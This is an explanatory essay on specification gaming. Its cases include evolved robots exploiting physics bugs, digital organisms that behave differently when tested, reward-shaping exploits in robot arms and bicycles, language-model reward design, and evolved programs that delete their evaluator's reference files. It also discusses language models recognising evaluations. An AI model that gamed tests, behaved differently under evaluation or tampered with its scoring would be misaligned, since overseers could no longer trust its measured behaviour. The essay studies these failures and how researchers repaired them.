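Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots, whose bodies consist of flexible cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were easier to simulate reliably.

Since the body itself was evolving, selection could change the precision of the physics. Lehman and colleagues describe the result in these steps:

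1. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator used long time steps for them.
2. During a long step, the lowest cells could move down into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision.
3. When the simulator found a cell inside the ground, it applied an upward force to push the cell out.
4. This force gave the robot energy that its muscles had not supplied. The robot vibrated and drifted quickly along the ground.

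The length of the step matters a great deal here. A cell moving down at one metre per second sinks at most 0.1 mm into the ground during a step of a tenth of a millisecond, but up to 5 mm during a step of five milliseconds. If the corrective force behaves like a spring, the energy it stores grows with the square of the depth, so a cell 50 times deeper gets 2,500 times as much energy. (These numbers are invented, but the relationship holds for any simple spring.)

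Cheney and colleagues made three changes:

- They increased the damping on contact with the ground, so that a cell lost more of its speed when the simulator pushed it out.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot, which ruled out the very small bodies that had received the longest time steps.
- They adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce how far cells could sink into the ground.

Lehman and colleagues mention no further exploits in this system. They describe the three changes together, so we cannot tell whether one of them would have been enough. The minimum size looks like the weakest on its own, since it only prevents the smallest bodies from using the collision error, while the third change is closer to the cause.

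Sims's improved simulator also varied its time step, but it did so based on an estimate of the error in the calculation. Cheney's original rule used the number of cells as a proxy for that error. The proxy was reasonable for robots that a person might design, but it let evolving robots lower the precision of the physics without moving differently.

Soft robots have continued to exploit simulators. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a blog post from the University of Tsukuba, describes a student who used a standard genetic algorithm to evolve a virtual soft robot. The student sent a graph of the best score in each generation. It started low, rose and levelled off, as the supervisor would have expected from a working algorithm. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed that the best robot was using a bug in the physics to fly away.

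The post does not say what the bug was or how the student fixed it. The Tsukuba case is useful because the graph looked normal, with nothing in the numbers to suggest a problem. Krčah had a reason to look at his tipping poles, since they had scored almost ten times better than earlier creatures.

### A physics model that failed twice

The physicists who supplied William Punch with their carbon model hoped to find a new molecule like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. When the first run put all the atoms at a single point, they asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had not ruled this out. Their one correction led to a different violation, and they gave up.

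It may seem odd that a well-tested model failed so quickly. The reason is that a search for low energy is also a search for errors. For any arrangement of atoms x,

model energy(x) = true energy(x) + error(x).

The model's error may be close to zero for every arrangement that a chemist would normally consider. But the algorithm searches for the arrangement with the lowest predicted energy, and a large negative error lowers the prediction just as well as a low true energy does. If such an error exists anywhere, the search is likely to end up there. A model that accurately predicts the energy of known molecules can therefore still be unreliable for finding new ones.

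Correcting the carbon model for atoms at a single point removed one large error and left the others. The soft robots were easier to fix because their exploit depended on one mechanism, cells sinking into the ground, which the designers could weaken for every robot at once. The carbon model may have needed only one more correction, but the collaboration ended after two runs, before anyone could find out.

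*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search, guided by a language model, for three-dimensional structures that collect sunlight, and treats repeated failure as routine. The first runs produced extremely high scores from designs that could not exist. Some had separate tiers floating unsupported in the air. Others exploited the simulator's coarse handling of light.

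The researchers then repeatedly ran the search, examined the best designs with the help of a coding agent, and changed the scoring or the simulator to rule out any physical impossibility. Punch's physicists had in effect completed one round of this cycle and stopped at the second. The cycle still depends on someone noticing that a design is impossible, which is easy with a floating tier but may be hard with a subtle error in the optics.

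### From simulation to real hardware

A designer can check whether a simulated robot works in reality by building it. The difference between its behaviour in the simulator and in the world is called the reality gap. *Physical AI* (2026) divides this gap into several kinds, including dynamics gaps and objective gaps. In a dynamics gap, the simulated physics is wrong or incomplete. In an objective gap, the simulator counts something as a success that would not be one in reality, such as a part that reaches the right depth in a simulated socket but would not stay in a real one. Fixing an objective gap requires redefining the success criterion.

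*The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a four-legged robot for reinforcement learning research, reports policies that earned high rewards in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. The physical robot could not reproduce the behaviour.

Other designs have done much better. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolved robots that handle objects, without deciding in advance whether they should have fingers, claws or anything else. They then printed and assembled some of the winners and ran them in the real world without further training.

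| Task | In simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating objects | 3.66 radians per second | 1.39 radians per second |
| Picking up objects | 99% success | About 8 in 10 attempts |
| Pulling a cube out of a pipe | Success in every training episode | Equally successful |

The real robot turned objects at about 38 percent of its simulated speed. An exploit need not explain the gap, because the real tests used varied objects, weighing 16 to 687 g, that the robot had not handled in training, and real friction and motors always differ somewhat from their simulated versions. The robot was still almost twice as fast as the best earlier design that Guo and colleagues compared it with. A second evolved rotator turned real cubes even faster, at 1.78 radians per second, but failed with all the other test objects.

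In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) describe robots made of several identical modules, each a pair of links with one motor. A computer searched for good ways to connect the modules and trained each design to walk on a flat simulated floor. The team built three of the designs, which walked outdoors over brick, grass, gravel, sand and mud without further training, although the simulator contained none of these surfaces. A single module could roll over concrete and uneven bricks but not over grass.

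During training, Yu and colleagues randomly varied the simulated robot's mass, friction, link lengths and other properties between trials. They also made it act on slightly outdated commands half the time, to imitate delays in the wireless connection. They credit this variation for the successful transfer. Nick Jakobi and colleagues had used noise in a similar way in the 1990s. Random variation lowers the scores of some exploits, because a trick that works only at one exact value of friction will fail in most trials. It is less likely to help against an error present at every setting, such as a floor that cells can sink into.

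Checking the simulator before evolution begins also helps. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) rebuilt a small commercial robot in a new simulator and verified each component before evolving any controllers for it.

How well a design appears to transfer from simulation to reality depends on what the researchers measure. Kriegman and colleagues studied robots made of up to eight soft cubes in a 2 × 2 × 2 block, where each position could be empty, passive or able to inflate. They simulated all 3⁸ = 6,561 possible robots and scored each by the distance from its start to its finish, in any direction. They built 108 of the robots and compared the movement of nine with the simulation.

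The two robots that travelled furthest in simulation also travelled furthest in reality, so the transfer succeeded by the original measure. But both real robots moved in the opposite direction from their simulated versions. In one, a cube that pushed the body forward in simulation pulled it backward on a real surface. Kriegman and colleagues tried many friction settings and a finer model of the cubes, but no version of the simulation matched the direction of all nine real robots. They suspect that the standard formula for friction, which ignores the area of contact, is too simple for this kind of movement.

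Later soft robots matched their simulations more closely. *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl* (2022) reports that all five optimised designs moved forward consistently when built. Four beat the hand-designed baseline, and the best came within one centimetre of its simulated result.

These successes come with a selection effect. Building a robot takes time and money, so researchers mostly build designs that look plausible in the simulator, not ones that fly away. The results therefore show how well the chosen designs transfer, and they probably overstate how well a simulator's top scorers would do if researchers built all of them.

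A more accurate simulator can produce worse robot policies. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied simulators that are neural networks trained to predict a four-legged robot's next state from its recent ones. He trained walking policies inside them and tested the policies in a conventional physics model he had built, though not on a real robot. He also took a published simulator of this kind and trained 18 copies of it a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's movements more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the original had produced policies that walked.

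A likely explanation is the same as for the carbon model. Prediction error is averaged over recorded movements, but a policy in training can move towards any state where the simulator overestimates the reward. Reducing the average error does not necessarily remove those overestimates.

Errors in a simulator can also lower a score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which a simulated robot must put an object into a container. In one trial, the robot placed a can correctly in a basket and let go. The physics engine, PhysX, then wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the thin wall of the basket. It removed the false overlap in a single time step, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out, and the test recorded a failure by the robot.

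Like the ground that pushed the soft robots upwards, the basket wall gave the can energy that had no physical source. This mostly hurt the robot's performance, so the case is not specification gaming, but it occasionally helped when a can flew up and landed back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed 19 successful trials that contained such an ejection, this time making the engine remove the overlap between can and wall more slowly, and 10 of them failed.

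They traced the fault to a fixed threshold in the engine's collision code and replaced it with a smaller one. On five container tasks, one robot control model then succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, compared with 89 before. On 39 other tasks its results hardly changed, going from 721 successes out of 780 to 719. The repair also changed which of five models ranked first. The original engine ranked them differently from tests on a real robot, while the repaired engine produced the same ranking as those tests.

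## Digital organisms that stopped reproducing when tested

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, wanted to keep a score constant, whereas the designers in the earlier cases wanted one to rise. He evolved computer programs that copy themselves, and he tried to delete every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs sped up anyway, and Ofria had to change his test twice before they stopped getting faster.

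### Why Ofria wanted to block faster mutants

Ofria's laboratory works with Avida, a software system described in a 2005 Discover profile. Each organism in Avida is a string of commands, including those for copying itself. Random copying errors are the mutations. Avida also feeds numbers to the organisms, and an organism that does something useful with them, such as adding two together, runs faster and so reproduces sooner. Avida has no explicit fitness function.

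According to Lehman and colleagues, whose collection includes Ofria's account, the experiment belonged to research on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A fast replicator can lose under those conditions if its program breaks easily. Suppose that one program makes ten copies in the time that another makes seven. At a low mutation rate, 95 percent of the first program's copies and 99 percent of the second's still work, so the first leads by 9.5 working copies to 6.9. At a high mutation rate, only 50 percent of the first program's copies work, compared with 90 percent of the second's, and the second leads by 6.3 to 5. (These numbers are invented.)

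*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), which Ofria co-wrote, confirmed this kind of effect in 40 pairs of digital populations. In a press release, Caltech explained the paper's phrase "survival of the flattest" using a landscape in which height represents replication speed. Fast but fragile programs are on a high, narrow peak, where a small step in any direction causes a large drop in speed, while slower, sturdier programs are on a low, broad peak.

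A lineage that takes over a population may have become more robust to mutations, or it may just have evolved a new calculation that speeds it up. To study robustness, Ofria had to prevent gains in speed, so that any remaining improvement would have to come from robustness. The intended task was therefore to keep mutations that increased speed out of the population, and the measure was a test that every mutant had to pass.

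### A test with the same numbers every time

The first version of the test worked as follows:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It ran the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.
4. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. In the normal environment, where the numbers varied, they replicated faster than their ancestors. The rule in step 3 deleted only mutants that replicated too fast, so mutants that did not replicate at all in the test were kept.

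In Discover's slightly different account, the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, which would have removed their extra speed without necessarily stopping them from replicating. A mutant passes the test if it stops either replicating or processing numbers.

An organism could "recognise" the test using only a command whose effect depends on an input, such as an instruction that skips the copying commands whenever the first number has a certain value. Neither account describes the order of the mutations, but a simple sequence is possible. A mutation that creates such a switch does not make the organism any faster, so it passes the test legitimately. After that, mutations that raise the organism's speed also pass, because the organism no longer replicates in the test. One switch can hide any number of these later improvements, which would explain why the rates stayed flat at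 first and then climbed.

The test may even have protected the switch. If the system compared the test results of a mutant and its parent, a mutant with a broken switch would replicate in the test when its parent had not. This would count as a higher replication rate, so the system would delete the mutant. Lehman and colleagues do not say which of the parent's rates the system used.

Ofria could also have deleted any mutant that failed to replicate in the test. This would have lost almost nothing, since a truly sterile organism leaves no descendants anyway. But it would have caught only organisms that stopped replicating completely, not those that dropped their calculations and replicated at their parent's old speed.

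### Random numbers and doing a calculation half the time

In the second version of the test, Ofria instead drew the inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment, so organisms could no longer tell the two apart. Lehman and colleagues report that this helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the calculations that made them faster. They could have used the random inputs to do this. For example, a program that adds its inputs only when the first one is even will do so about half the time.

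A simplified model shows why this pays. Let p be the probability that a mutant does the calculation on any given occasion. It passes the test if it happens not to do the calculation there, which has probability 1 − p. In the normal environment it then does the calculation a fraction p of the time and gets that fraction of the full gain in speed. On average, a new mutant can expect

p(1 − p)

of the full gain.

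| Probability of doing the calculation (p) | Chance of passing the test | Share of the full gain after passing | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The expected share equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it is greatest when p is one half, the value Lehman and colleagues use in their example of an organism with a 50 percent chance of surviving the test.

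The model assumes that the test contains only one opportunity to do the calculation, that doing it there always leads to deletion, and that what happens in the test doesn't affect what happens later. It also assumes that each mutant is tested only once. This last assumption matters most because only speed counts after a mutant has passed, so a survivor with p = 0.9 would outgrow one with p = 0.5. Only one in ten mutants with p = 0.9 would survive the test, but a large population produces many mutants.

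Repeated testing can hold p down. The system tests an organism's offspring again whenever they carry a new mutation. If the calculation doubles an organism's speed and a fraction u of its offspring carry mutations, the lineage grows in proportion to

(1 + p)(1 − up).

The first factor is the speed of copying and the second is the share of offspring that survive. When half of all offspring carry mutations, the best p is again one half, and a lineage with that p grows 12.5 percent faster than one that never does the calculation. When only a tenth carry mutations, growth increases with p all the way to 1. Ofria was interested in high mutation rates, where frequent tests would have favoured organisms that did their calculations less often.

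He could also have tested each mutant several times and deleted it if it was fast in any test. With n independent tests, the expected share becomes p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is greatest at p = 1/(n + 1). Ten tests would reduce the maximum expected share from 25 percent to 3.5 percent, and a hundred tests would reduce it to less than 0.4 percent. The maximum never reaches zero, though, and a hundred tests take a hundred times as much computing as one.

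### Measuring speed in the normal environment

Ofria's final version removed the separate test. It tracked replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and eliminated any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues call this fix successful.

In the model, an organism benefits from being slow in one place and fast in another. It can no longer do this when the system measures speed in the place where speed produces descendants. If an organism does the calculation half the time, the system will record that it is faster on average than its ancestors. It can avoid this by never doing the calculation, but then it gains nothing.

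Comparing an organism with its earlier ancestors, not only its parent, can also reveal gains in speed too small to detect in one generation. If each of 100 successive mutants were 1 percent faster than the one before, a slightly noisy comparison with the parent might miss every step, yet the last mutant would be 2.7 times as fast as the first. Lehman and colleagues do not report that this happened.

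They also give no figures for how long the final version ran or how steady the rates remained, so we have only Ofria's word that it worked. In the Discover profile, he still said of his organisms, "I can't get them to stop adapting". He may have found the third version after that interview, or the magazine may have left it out.

### Food and poison in a predictable order

Another experiment in the Lehman collection needed only one repair. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. They evolved small networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which items were food and which were poison. A network received a reward signal after eating food and a punishment signal after eating poison, and these signals could change the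 strength of its connections.

From the start, the designers decided at random in each generation which items were poisonous, so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks. In an early version, however, food and poison always alternated. Networks evolved that scored highly with almost no connections and no internal neurons. They ignored most of the information about which item was in front of them and instead reversed their response to the last reward.

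One rule of this kind is to eat unless the previous item brought a reward. A network that follows it eats the first food item, skips the poison that comes next, eats again, and so on. If the sequence begins with poison, the network makes one mistake and then none for the rest of its life. It has learned nothing about the items and so has nothing to forget, which means the experiment could not have answered the question it was designed for.

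Ellefsen and his co-authors fixed this by randomising the order of the items. In the published design, a network encounters four items each day, two food and two poison. The set of items changes between a summer and a winter season, each five days long, and a lifetime lasts three years. A perfect network scores 1, while one that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5.

The random order still left some pattern. Each day has exactly two food items, so when the first item is food, the second is poison two times out of three. Working through the six possible orders gives the old rule a score of about 0.54. Even a network with a complete record of the day's earlier items could average at most 0.71 without sensing the next one.

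Ellefsen and colleagues ran 100 evolutionary trials that selected networks only for performance, each with 400 networks over 20,000 generations. The best networks reached a median score of 0.78. In another 100 trials, selection also favoured networks with fewer connections, and the median was 0.94. Both medians are too high for networks that ignore the items.

In the repaired experiment, Ellefsen and colleagues also erased everything the networks had learned each time a season ended. Both groups then scored 0.91, so the advantage of having fewer connections had depended on remembering earlier seasons.

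### Why one repair was enough for the food study

Both experiments used randomness to counter an exploit, after which selection favoured the behaviour the designers wanted. In the food study, randomness reduced the exploit's score from nearly perfect to little better than chance, while learning could still earn a high score. The pattern that remained in the daily order did no harm because a network gained far more by learning the items.

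Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, but their environment continued to reward speed. Randomising the inputs made the test harder to game, but a faster organism that passed still left more descendants. Selection therefore favoured organisms that reproduced more slowly in the test than afterwards, even if only by luck. The networks in the food study could not exploit such a difference, because the score that decided which of them reproduced came from the same trials in which they ate.

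This suggests that the number of repairs depended less on how clever the exploit was than on what selection favoured after the exploit was removed. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the comparison fits Ofria's third version, which worked by removing the reward for getting past the test.

### Language models and recognisable tests

Language models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time. As with Ofria's first test, behaviour in a recognisable test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, but recognising a test is not evidence of evading it. Ofria's organisms evolved their response because the test deleted faster mutants that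 lacked it, whereas Li and colleagues measured only whether models could identify a test when asked. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of recognition, changed behaviour and control across open models, and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was significant.

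## A robot arm and a bicycle: rewards rewritten by hand

In two well-known cases from reinforcement learning, agents exploited rewards for partial progress that their designers had added to help them learn. In 2017, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another, but it turned the first brick upside down. In 1998, two other researchers wanted a simulated bicycle to ride to a distant goal, but it went round in circles.

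### Why designers reward partial progress

The robot arm in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) had six joints and a three-fingered gripper. In each attempt, it had 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps, to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and press it onto another.

The simplest reward for this task gives one point for every step at which the bricks are stacked and nothing otherwise. It describes the task well, but an untrained agent would almost never receive it by accident. If random movements lifted the brick in one attempt out of 1,000, and one lifted brick in 1,000 then landed in place, the agent would succeed once in a million attempts. Popov and colleagues trained their successful agents in fewer than 10 million steps, or about 67,000 attempts, so an agent with these odds would probably finish training without receiving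 a reward. When they tried this reward on the full task, their agents made no progress.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, or adding rewards for steps on the way to the goal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents in a small grid world where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents succeeded in 2.3 percent of attempts when they were rewarded only for reaching the goal, and in every attempt when they also received hand-written rewards for the intermediate steps.

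However, each added term rewards the agent for something other than the task. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that every extra component gives the agent something new to exploit.

### The staged reward for stacking

Popov and colleagues used five terms:

| Term | Condition | Points per step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Fingers get closer to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 | Guides the arm before it touches anything |
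| Reach | Fingers are within a box around the brick | 0.125 | Marks the end of the approach |
| Grasp | Brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 | Rewards picking the brick up |
| Carry | Lifted brick gets closer to its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 | Guides the arm from lifting to stacking |
| Stack | Bricks are stacked | 1 | Rewards the task itself |

The rewards rise from stage to stage, so that the arm earns more by finishing a stage than by staying in it. An arm that lifts the brick after 50 steps and holds it until the end earns 25 points over the remaining 100 steps, while an arm that has stacked the brick by then earns 100.

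With only the grasp and stack reward terms, agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reach term made them learn to grasp much sooner, but they got no further. Of the combinations tested, only the full set produced agents that stacked the bricks.

Even with rising amounts, the reward terms caused problems during development. Some agents learned a grip that satisfied the reach and grasp terms but was unsuitable for stacking. Others kept holding the brick because letting go would end the grasp reward before the stack reward began.

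A rough calculation shows why holding the brick can earn more reward than trying to stack it. Suppose 100 steps remain and lowering the brick into place takes ten unrewarded steps. Holding the brick earns 25 points, and a successful stack earns 90. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average only when it succeeds more than 28 percent of the time, and an agent early in training cannot succeed that often.

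The carry term does not remove this problem. An arm that hovers just short of the second brick can earn up to 50 points in the same period, so trying to stack earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 56 percent of the time. The term probably helped anyway because it brought the brick close enough for small random movements to complete the stack.

### The upturned brick

The paper describes its most famous failure in part of one sentence. The agent flipped the brick because the program calculated the grasp reward from the wrong reference point on it. Krakovna and colleagues, whose article made the case widely known, say this point was on the brick's bottom face. The agent could therefore collect the reward for picking up the brick by turning it over without holding it, much as Krčah's tipping poles raised their feet without jumping.

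The article describes a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that higher was better. One reader asked why the arm had not put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna and colleagues replied that the agent received a fixed bonus once the face was more than 3 cm up. Turning the brick over on the table earned the whole bonus, so lifting it higher would have been extra work for the same reward.

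In the published reward, the grasp term applies when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, which Popov and colleagues say is possible only if the arm is holding it. They do not say which point on the brick they measured in the end. The centre would be a natural choice, because it is at about the same height whichever way up the brick lies. The arm would still briefly receive the grasp reward if it knocked the brick into the air, so a more direct test would also check that the fingers are touching the brick.

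Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding two conditions for a finished stack. The brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. They warn that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

The repairs worked in this case. In 1,000 trials from random starting positions, the trained arm stacked the bricks 95.5 percent of the time.

Popov and colleagues also avoided intermediate rewards by changing the starting conditions. They let a trained controller perform the task for a random number of steps, then handed control to the learner. The learner sometimes began just short of success, so it often received the success-only reward. All of the agents in this experiment learned the full task within a million steps. This method leaves no partial reward to exploit, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.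 A simpler version, in which some attempts began with the brick already in the gripper, was not enough for agents to learn the task without intermediate rewards.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for heading in the wrong direction. According to their description, quoted in a University of Toronto lecture, the bicycle circled its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They recognised that this behaviour earned reward under the function they had written.

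If dₜ is the distance to the goal after step t, a simple reward of this kind is

approach reward = max(0, dₜ₋₁ − dₜ).

Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points once. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns 60 points per lap, because the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away. The circling bicycle is ahead after 17 laps, or about 3.2 km, and can keep earning points for as long as it stays upright.

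The missing penalty suggests a repair, which is to subtract as much for moving away as the agent earns for moving closer:

progress reward = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ.

When we add this up over a ride, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving the starting distance minus the final distance, so a full lap now earns nothing. The Toronto lecture repairs a simplified version of the problem in the same way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result about which added rewards are harmless.

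Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes their solution as two neural networks, one that kept the bicycle balanced and one that steered it towards a point 1,000 metres away. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complains that the agent still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. That is a fair criticism of its riding, but the task was to reach the goal, which does not require a straight line.

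The need for intermediate rewards also depends on the learning algorithm. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* reports that, about twenty years later, a single agent with a newer algorithm learned to ride to the target without shaping. As algorithms improve, a designer may be able to remove a risky reward term instead of repairing it.

Penalties for moving the wrong way can have loopholes of their own. Isaac Lab's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for users of a robot simulator, trains a small wheeled robot to drive in a commanded direction. Its reward is

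forward speed × alignment,

where alignment is positive when the robot faces the commanded direction and negative when it faces the opposite way. Driving forwards in the wrong direction gives a negative reward, as it should. But some robots learned to drive in reverse when the command pointed behind them. Their speed and alignment were both negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive.

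The tutorial notes that this may be acceptable, since the robot travels in the commanded direction. It would be a problem if the robot had a camera only at the front. A designer who wanted the robot to turn around first could give the product as a reward only when the forward speed is positive.

### Eureka and rewards written by language models

People wrote all of these rewards, and a more careful author might have avoided some of the mistakes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the job to GPT-4. An earlier system had used language models to fill in reward templates that people had written, while Eureka let the model write the whole reward function as code. It works as follows:

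1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
3. The system trains an agent on each candidate and scores the agent with a separate measure of success, F, which people have supplied.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, along with a record of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
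5. The cycle runs for five rounds, and the whole search runs five times.

Eureka is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are reward functions, and it tries up to 400 of them per task. Its rewards outscored those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks. Its first attempts were often poor, and much of its success came from the repeated rounds.

Both the selection and the final comparison used F. If an agent exploits a loophole in a candidate reward, it will probably score badly on F, and the search will drop that candidate. But the search will favour rewards that lead agents to exploit a loophole in F itself. Eureka therefore makes the human author responsible for F instead of the reward. This is often an improvement, since F can simply test for success, even if success would be too rare for an agent to learn from F directly.

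Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with the best reward Eureka had found using F and once with a reward it found using a person's written comments instead. Twenty people then compared videos of the two, and a large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, although it was slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

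### How machine-written rewards fail

Without a search like Eureka's, a language model can make the same mistake as Randløv and Alstrøm. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for 13 tasks. For the key-and-door task, one of its reward functions gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. If solving the task is worth one point, 50 steps forward are worth the same. The agent walked in circles to collect these points and solved the task only about 5 percent of the time.

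This table shows average success rates on four of the grid-world tasks. The third column gives results when the model wrote the reward once, and the fourth gives results when it was warned about common failures and could revise the reward up to three times after short training runs.

| Task | No added rewards | Model, one attempt | Model, with revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
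| Corridor with a locked room | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four connected rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Neither people nor the model consistently wrote better rewards. In the corridor, agents did far better with the model's revised rewards than with the hand-written ones, though results varied widely between runs. In the four rooms, agents did best with no added rewards and worst with the hand-written ones.

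An agent can have a low success rate without gaming the reward. Some of the model's reward functions used the simulator's interface incorrectly, for instance by confusing the codes for different actions, and a few gave rewards too small to matter. The interface errors disappeared when the model had a complete description of the interface.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect gaming automatically. Their program warned the model when an agent's average reward was above 0.5 but its success rate was below 20 percent, the pattern the circling agent had produced. The warning could be wrong, because an agent that is still learning may show the same pattern. In a test on the corridor task, success rose from 71 to 100 percent when they switched the warning off. With only three runs per version, the difference could be partly chance.

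The revisions may matter less than they appear to in the table. Wang and colleagues later gave the one-attempt version the same interface description and general advice about common failures as the repeated-revision version, and tested three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences between one attempt and repeated revision was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

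Machine-written rewards can also work well. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4's rewards on ten tasks for robot arms, including pushing, picking up and inserting objects. The agents learned to complete all ten, with high success rates on most. When GPT-4 wrote control programs instead of rewards, the programs solved none of the tasks.

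Success is harder to define when the request concerns how a robot should move. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot can earn a high reward for moving forward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. The ROOT system uses a second model to describe what is wrong in videos of each trained robot, and it keeps a record of earlier attempts to guide the next reward.

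They compared ROOT with several other systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rewards. The scores below measure how well the robot's footfalls matched the requested pattern. The trot scores also include speed and smoothness.

| Requested movement | Eureka | Text2Reward | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6% | 78.1% | 86.8% |
| Canter | 0.8% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Crawl sideways like a crab | 1.8% | 65.2% | 47.7% |
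| Creep forward like a spider | 1.0% | 15.9% | 35.5% |

Each figure comes from three test runs of one trained robot, so Eureka's 0.8 percent does not necessarily mean it would fail at cantering every time. Sadikoglu and colleagues do not report whether the low-scoring robots had earned high rewards, as gaming would require, or had failed to learn. These results, like the main results of Wang and colleagues, come from language models released in 2025, and stronger models may write better rewards.

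The footfall scores are proxies. ROOT scored lower than Text2Reward on the crab crawl, yet human viewers preferred its movement to that of the other systems taken together. Ratings by video models were no more reliable. LAPP, another system, trained the robot on a language model's preferences between movements instead of on reward code. Its trot had a footfall score of 0 percent, but a panel of three video models gave it an average of 3.94 out of 5 for matching the request.

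## Evolved programs and the code that scores them

In Eureka, a language model wrote the rewards and people supplied the measure of success. Other systems evolve a program to do the task, and an evaluator, usually written by people, runs and scores each candidate. A simulated creature can exploit a mistake in the scoring code but cannot edit that code. An evolved program often runs on the same computer as its evaluator, so it may be able to delete the evaluator's files or change what the checks measure.

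### GenProg and tests written for people

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. A user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg produces altered versions. Versions that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe three exploits, which they attribute to people writing tests with human programmers in mind.

In the first, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order. For an output y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, this means

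yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every pair of neighbours.

GenProg produced a program that skipped the sorting code and always returned an empty list. An empty list counts as sorted because it has no adjacent elements that could be out of order.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input would not be enough. Given 3, 1, 2, a program could return 3, 3, 3, which has the right length and is in order. A complete test checks that the output is in order and contains each number as many times as the input does.

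In another project, the fitness function compared each program's output with the ideal output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran. With no ideal output to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

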